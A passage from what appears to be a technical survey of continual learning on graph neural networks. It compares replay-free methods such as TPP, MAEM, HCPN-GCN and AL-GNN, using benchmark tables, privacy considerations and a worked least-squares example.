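Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no past records, which protects against those records leaking. But if a person asks a company to delete their data, that data has already influenced the old weights and the importance scores. Removing its influence exactly would mean retraining without that person's data, which the company can't do if it has discarded everyone else's.

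A method that uses no replay may still depend on old data. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, old nodes stay in the graph with their features and edges, and only their labels cannot be used. A replay buffer in the same system would add little more than a few thousand labels. A strict deletion rule would also require removing the old nodes from the graph, which neither study tests.

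### TPP: guessing the task

TPP (task profiling and prompting) trains a few vectors, called prompts, for each task. At test time it infers the task and applies the matching prompts. Training on a new task does not change the old prompts, and Yuan and colleagues measured an AF of 0.0 on all five datasets.

The experiments used three prompts per task. If each prompt is as long as a node's feature vector, the prompts for all 35 CoraFull tasks contain about 0.9 million numbers, a fifth of what merged EWC needs. The table gives AP with a GCN.

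| | CoraFull | Citeseer | Arxiv | Reddit | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, with task tag | 92.5 | 75.8 | 85.5 | 99.5 | 93.6 |
| TPP, no tag | 93.1 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 99.4 | 93.4 |
| PDGNN, no tag | 81.1 | 75.6 | 52.7 | 97.6 | 75.8 |
| EWC, no tag | 15.4 | 31.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

TPP performs as well without the task tag as with it, so it must identify the task almost every time. It very probably does not do this separately for each paper. On Arxiv, joint training on all 40 classes reached only 46.4% in the 2022 benchmark, and a method that could reliably place a single paper in one of 20 tasks would have solved most of that classification problem.

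TPP probably infers the task from many nodes together. The survey's experiments have no inter-task edges, so each task's nodes form a separate graph and can all be assigned to a task in one decision. Suppose a method finds the right task for 70% of individual nodes, with independent errors. A majority vote over 100 nodes from the same task would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

Some applications supply grouped nodes; a library, for example, might receive a whole archive of biology papers at once. A mixed queue of new papers has no such groups, and if papers cited work in other fields, the tasks would not have separate graphs. TPP's lead over replay therefore applies to grouped test nodes, and these results don't show how much of it would remain without the grouping.

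TAAM, which also infers the task, depends on grouping in the same way. According to Chen and colleagues, its original evaluation assigns an entire test subgraph to one task. Their test graph mixes nodes from many tasks, so they had to change it to infer the task for each node separately, and this version scored 38.0% on CoraFull.

### MAEM: one small model per task

Chen and colleagues' own method, MAEM, makes the decision node by node and keeps the inter-task edges. It smooths each node's features over its neighbours with SGC. Then, for each task, it trains and freezes an expert, which contains a classifier for the task's classes and an autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input.

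At test time, MAEM hides about a tenth of a node's smoothed features and has every expert reconstruct the full vector. The expert with the smallest error classifies the node. An expert trained on biology papers has learned which words tend to occur together in biology, so it should reconstruct a biology paper's features better than one trained on physics papers. MAEM has no shared component that trains on the newest classes, which removes the usual source of recency bias.

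The next table gives AP without the task tag. CoraFull has 17 tasks of four classes each, Arxiv has ten tasks of four classes, Coauthor-CS has seven tasks of two classes, and WikiCS has five tasks of two classes. DeLoMe is a replay method that stores synthetic nodes.

| | CoraFull | Arxiv | Coauthor-CS | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 6.9 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 20.2 |
| EWC | 7.4 | 6.9 | 17.1 | 19.7 |
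| ER-GNN | 6.7 | 7.3 | 47.6 | 23.6 |
| CaT | 52.4 | 39.5 | 88.4 | 74.4 |
| DeLoMe | 61.4 | 34.4 | 84.0 | 68.5 |
| PDGNN | 54.6 | 48.9 | 89.1 | 70.9 |
| MAEM | 65.5 | 46.4 | 90.8 | 76.8 |
| MAEM, experts merged | 63.0 | 42.0 | 89.7 | 69.3 |

MAEM beat the best replay method by 2 to 4 points on three of the datasets and trailed PDGNN by 2.6 points on Arxiv. Its advantage was much smaller than TPP's, but its test was harder and closer to a real citation network. EWC again scored close to the bare model.

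Almost all of MAEM's errors on CoraFull come from choosing the wrong expert. It chose the right expert for about 70% of test nodes and classified 68% of all test nodes correctly, so the right expert, once chosen, nearly always gave the correct class. The choice also depends on the graph, and without the smoothing step, AP on CoraFull fell from 65.5% to 26.9%.

MAEM still forgets some of what it learned, even though its experts are frozen. Its AF on CoraFull was −7.9, because each new expert makes it more likely that an old node is misplaced, and new edges change the old nodes' smoothed features. Chen and colleagues prove that task order makes no difference if there are no inter-task edges, there is no merging, and training finds the same solution each time. The other methods would benefit from this property, since task order strongly affected them on skeleton data.

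The number of experts grows with the number of tasks, and every test node has to go through all of them. MAEM therefore sets a limit and, on reaching it, merges the two experts it has used least. It lines up their hidden units, averages their weights, and trains the merged expert to imitate the two old ones on synthetic vectors generated from them. Merging lowered AP by 2.5 points on CoraFull and 7.5 on WikiCS. Without the imitation step, the merged version's AP on CoraFull fell from 63.0% to 45.2%.

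This procedure also weakens the privacy argument for frozen models. On Arxiv, the experts classified the synthetic vectors with 81.5% accuracy on average, compared with 91.5% for real ones, so the frozen experts retain a good deal of information about the old data. The vectors are smoothed examples that resemble each class, not copies of particular papers, but an outsider who obtained the experts could generate them too.

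Chen and colleagues report no training times or storage totals for MAEM, so it is unclear whether it takes less time or memory than PDGNN, whose buffer holds one vector per stored node.

### HCPN-GCN: prototypes

Prototypes are another way to summarise old data without storing nodes. *HCPN-GCN* (Silva, Freitas and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that represents each node by its closest prototypes and updates only those. If no prototype is close enough, the network adds a new one. HCPN-GCN replaces the earlier method's single-point prototypes with cones, each with a direction and an angle, so one prototype covers a whole region.

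On Cora, the network learned about 58 prototypes at the lowest level with cones and about 1,675 with points. AP was also slightly higher with cones, at 93.8% against 92.0%. However, storage is hardly a problem on a graph as small as Cora.

HCPN-GCN needs the task tag, so its scores are not comparable with those of MAEM or TPP without the tag. It reached 94.7% on CoraFull with no forgetting. Silva and colleagues compare this with 93.0% for MAS and 95.2% for joint training from the 2022 benchmark, but those figures come from 35 tasks of two classes, while they describe their own stream as 14 tasks of five. On Arxiv, with a similar mismatch, HCPN-GCN scored 83.4% and MAS 88.4%. The gaps on CoraFull and Arxiv are therefore not fair measures of the difference between the methods. Silva and colleagues did not compare HCPN-GCN with replay.

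### AL-GNN: updating the classifier with a formula

AL-GNN has a single classifier for all classes and computes its weights directly, without gradient descent. It first trains a GCN on half of the classes and freezes it. A fixed random layer then expands each node's output into a longer vector. Let $Z_s$ hold these vectors for the labelled nodes of session $s$, and let $Y_s$ hold their labels as zeros and ones. The classifier that best fits all the labels so far, in the least-squares sense, is

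$$W_t = R_t\left[Z_0^\top Y_0 \;\cdots\; Z_t^\top Y_t\right], \qquad R_t = \left(\sum_{s=0}^{t} Z_s^\top Z_s + \gamma I\right)^{-1}$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. The old nodes appear only inside sums. AL-GNN can therefore keep $R$ and the current classifier, discard the old vectors, and update both when new classes arrive:

$$W_t = \left[\,W_{t-1} - R_t Z_t^\top Z_t W_{t-1} \;\;\; R_t Z_t^\top Y_t\,\right]$$

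The left block corrects the weights for old classes and the right block adds weights for the new ones.

Suppose each paper has a single feature and $\gamma = 1$. Two physics papers have features 2 and 1, so the physics weight is $(2+1)/(4+1+1) = 0.5$. A biology paper with feature −3 then arrives, and $R$ becomes $1/(6+9) = 1/15$. The physics weight changes to $0.5 - \frac{9}{15} \times 0.5 = 0.2$, and the biology weight is $-3/15 = -0.2$. Fitting all three papers together gives the same two weights, which classify every paper correctly.

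Lesort and colleagues' argument against weight penalties does not apply here, because $R$ keeps a summary of the old inputs.

AL-GNN needs only one round of ordinary training, which is why it took 7 seconds on CoraFull, while the bare model took 309 seconds for 36 rounds. $R$ takes 16 MB on CoraFull. On Arxiv, where the expanded vectors have 8,192 entries, it takes 268 MB, which is more than the 87 MB or so needed to store the features of every node in the graph. Accuracy on Arxiv hardly depended on the size of the expansion, so a much smaller matrix would probably have done as well.

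Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of new classes per session. The table gives AP for sessions that add one, five or ten classes, after a first session with half of the classes.

| | CoraFull | Arxiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 3.7 / 17.1 / 30.9 | 4.8 / 21.4 / 28.4 | 4.8 / 23.4 / 34.8 |
| EWC | 2.9 / 26.6 / 36.2 | 2.2 / 31.7 / 31.2 | 7.4 / 29.7 / 35.6 |
| MAS | 18.0 / 49.6 / 55.9 | 4.8 / 35.3 / 39.9 | 10.1 / 62.9 / 73.6 |
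| ER-GNN | 44.2 / 28.5 / 41.5 | 24.1 / 27.2 / 29.4 | 58.7 / 29.1 / 35.1 |
| ContinualGNN | 21.1 / 39.7 / 46.4 | 28.1 / 48.9 / 54.5 | 34.9 / 42.6 / 66.5 |
| AL-GNN | 55.2 / 54.7 / 52.8 | 28.1 / 43.1 / 43.9 | 87.7 / 87.3 / 89.4 |

AL-GNN's score barely changes with session size on CoraFull and Reddit, as the formula would suggest. It has the highest score on every dataset when classes arrive one at a time, though its lead on Arxiv is very small. With larger sessions, ContinualGNN beats it on Arxiv, and MAS beats it on CoraFull at ten classes per session.

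MAS also beat ER-GNN on all three datasets when classes arrived five or ten at a time. This is the best evidence so far that a weight penalty can work without the task tag on a short stream, but it is hard to know how far to trust it. ER-GNN's scores on CoraFull and Reddit fell when the stream got shorter, when they should have risen, possibly because stored and new nodes were poorly balanced. A large first session also suits a penalty, because it has half of the classes to protect from the start. On eight equal tasks from Arxiv, Ko and colleagues measured only 12.5% for MAS.

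AL-GNN's main assumption is that the frozen GCN remains good enough for classes it never trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the low scores on Arxiv. Training the GCN on half of the classes first is also generous, since the usual benchmark begins with two, and a GCN trained on two classes might produce much less useful vectors. The method might still work in that case, since Donghi and colleagues used random message-passing weights and often came close to the performance of joint training.
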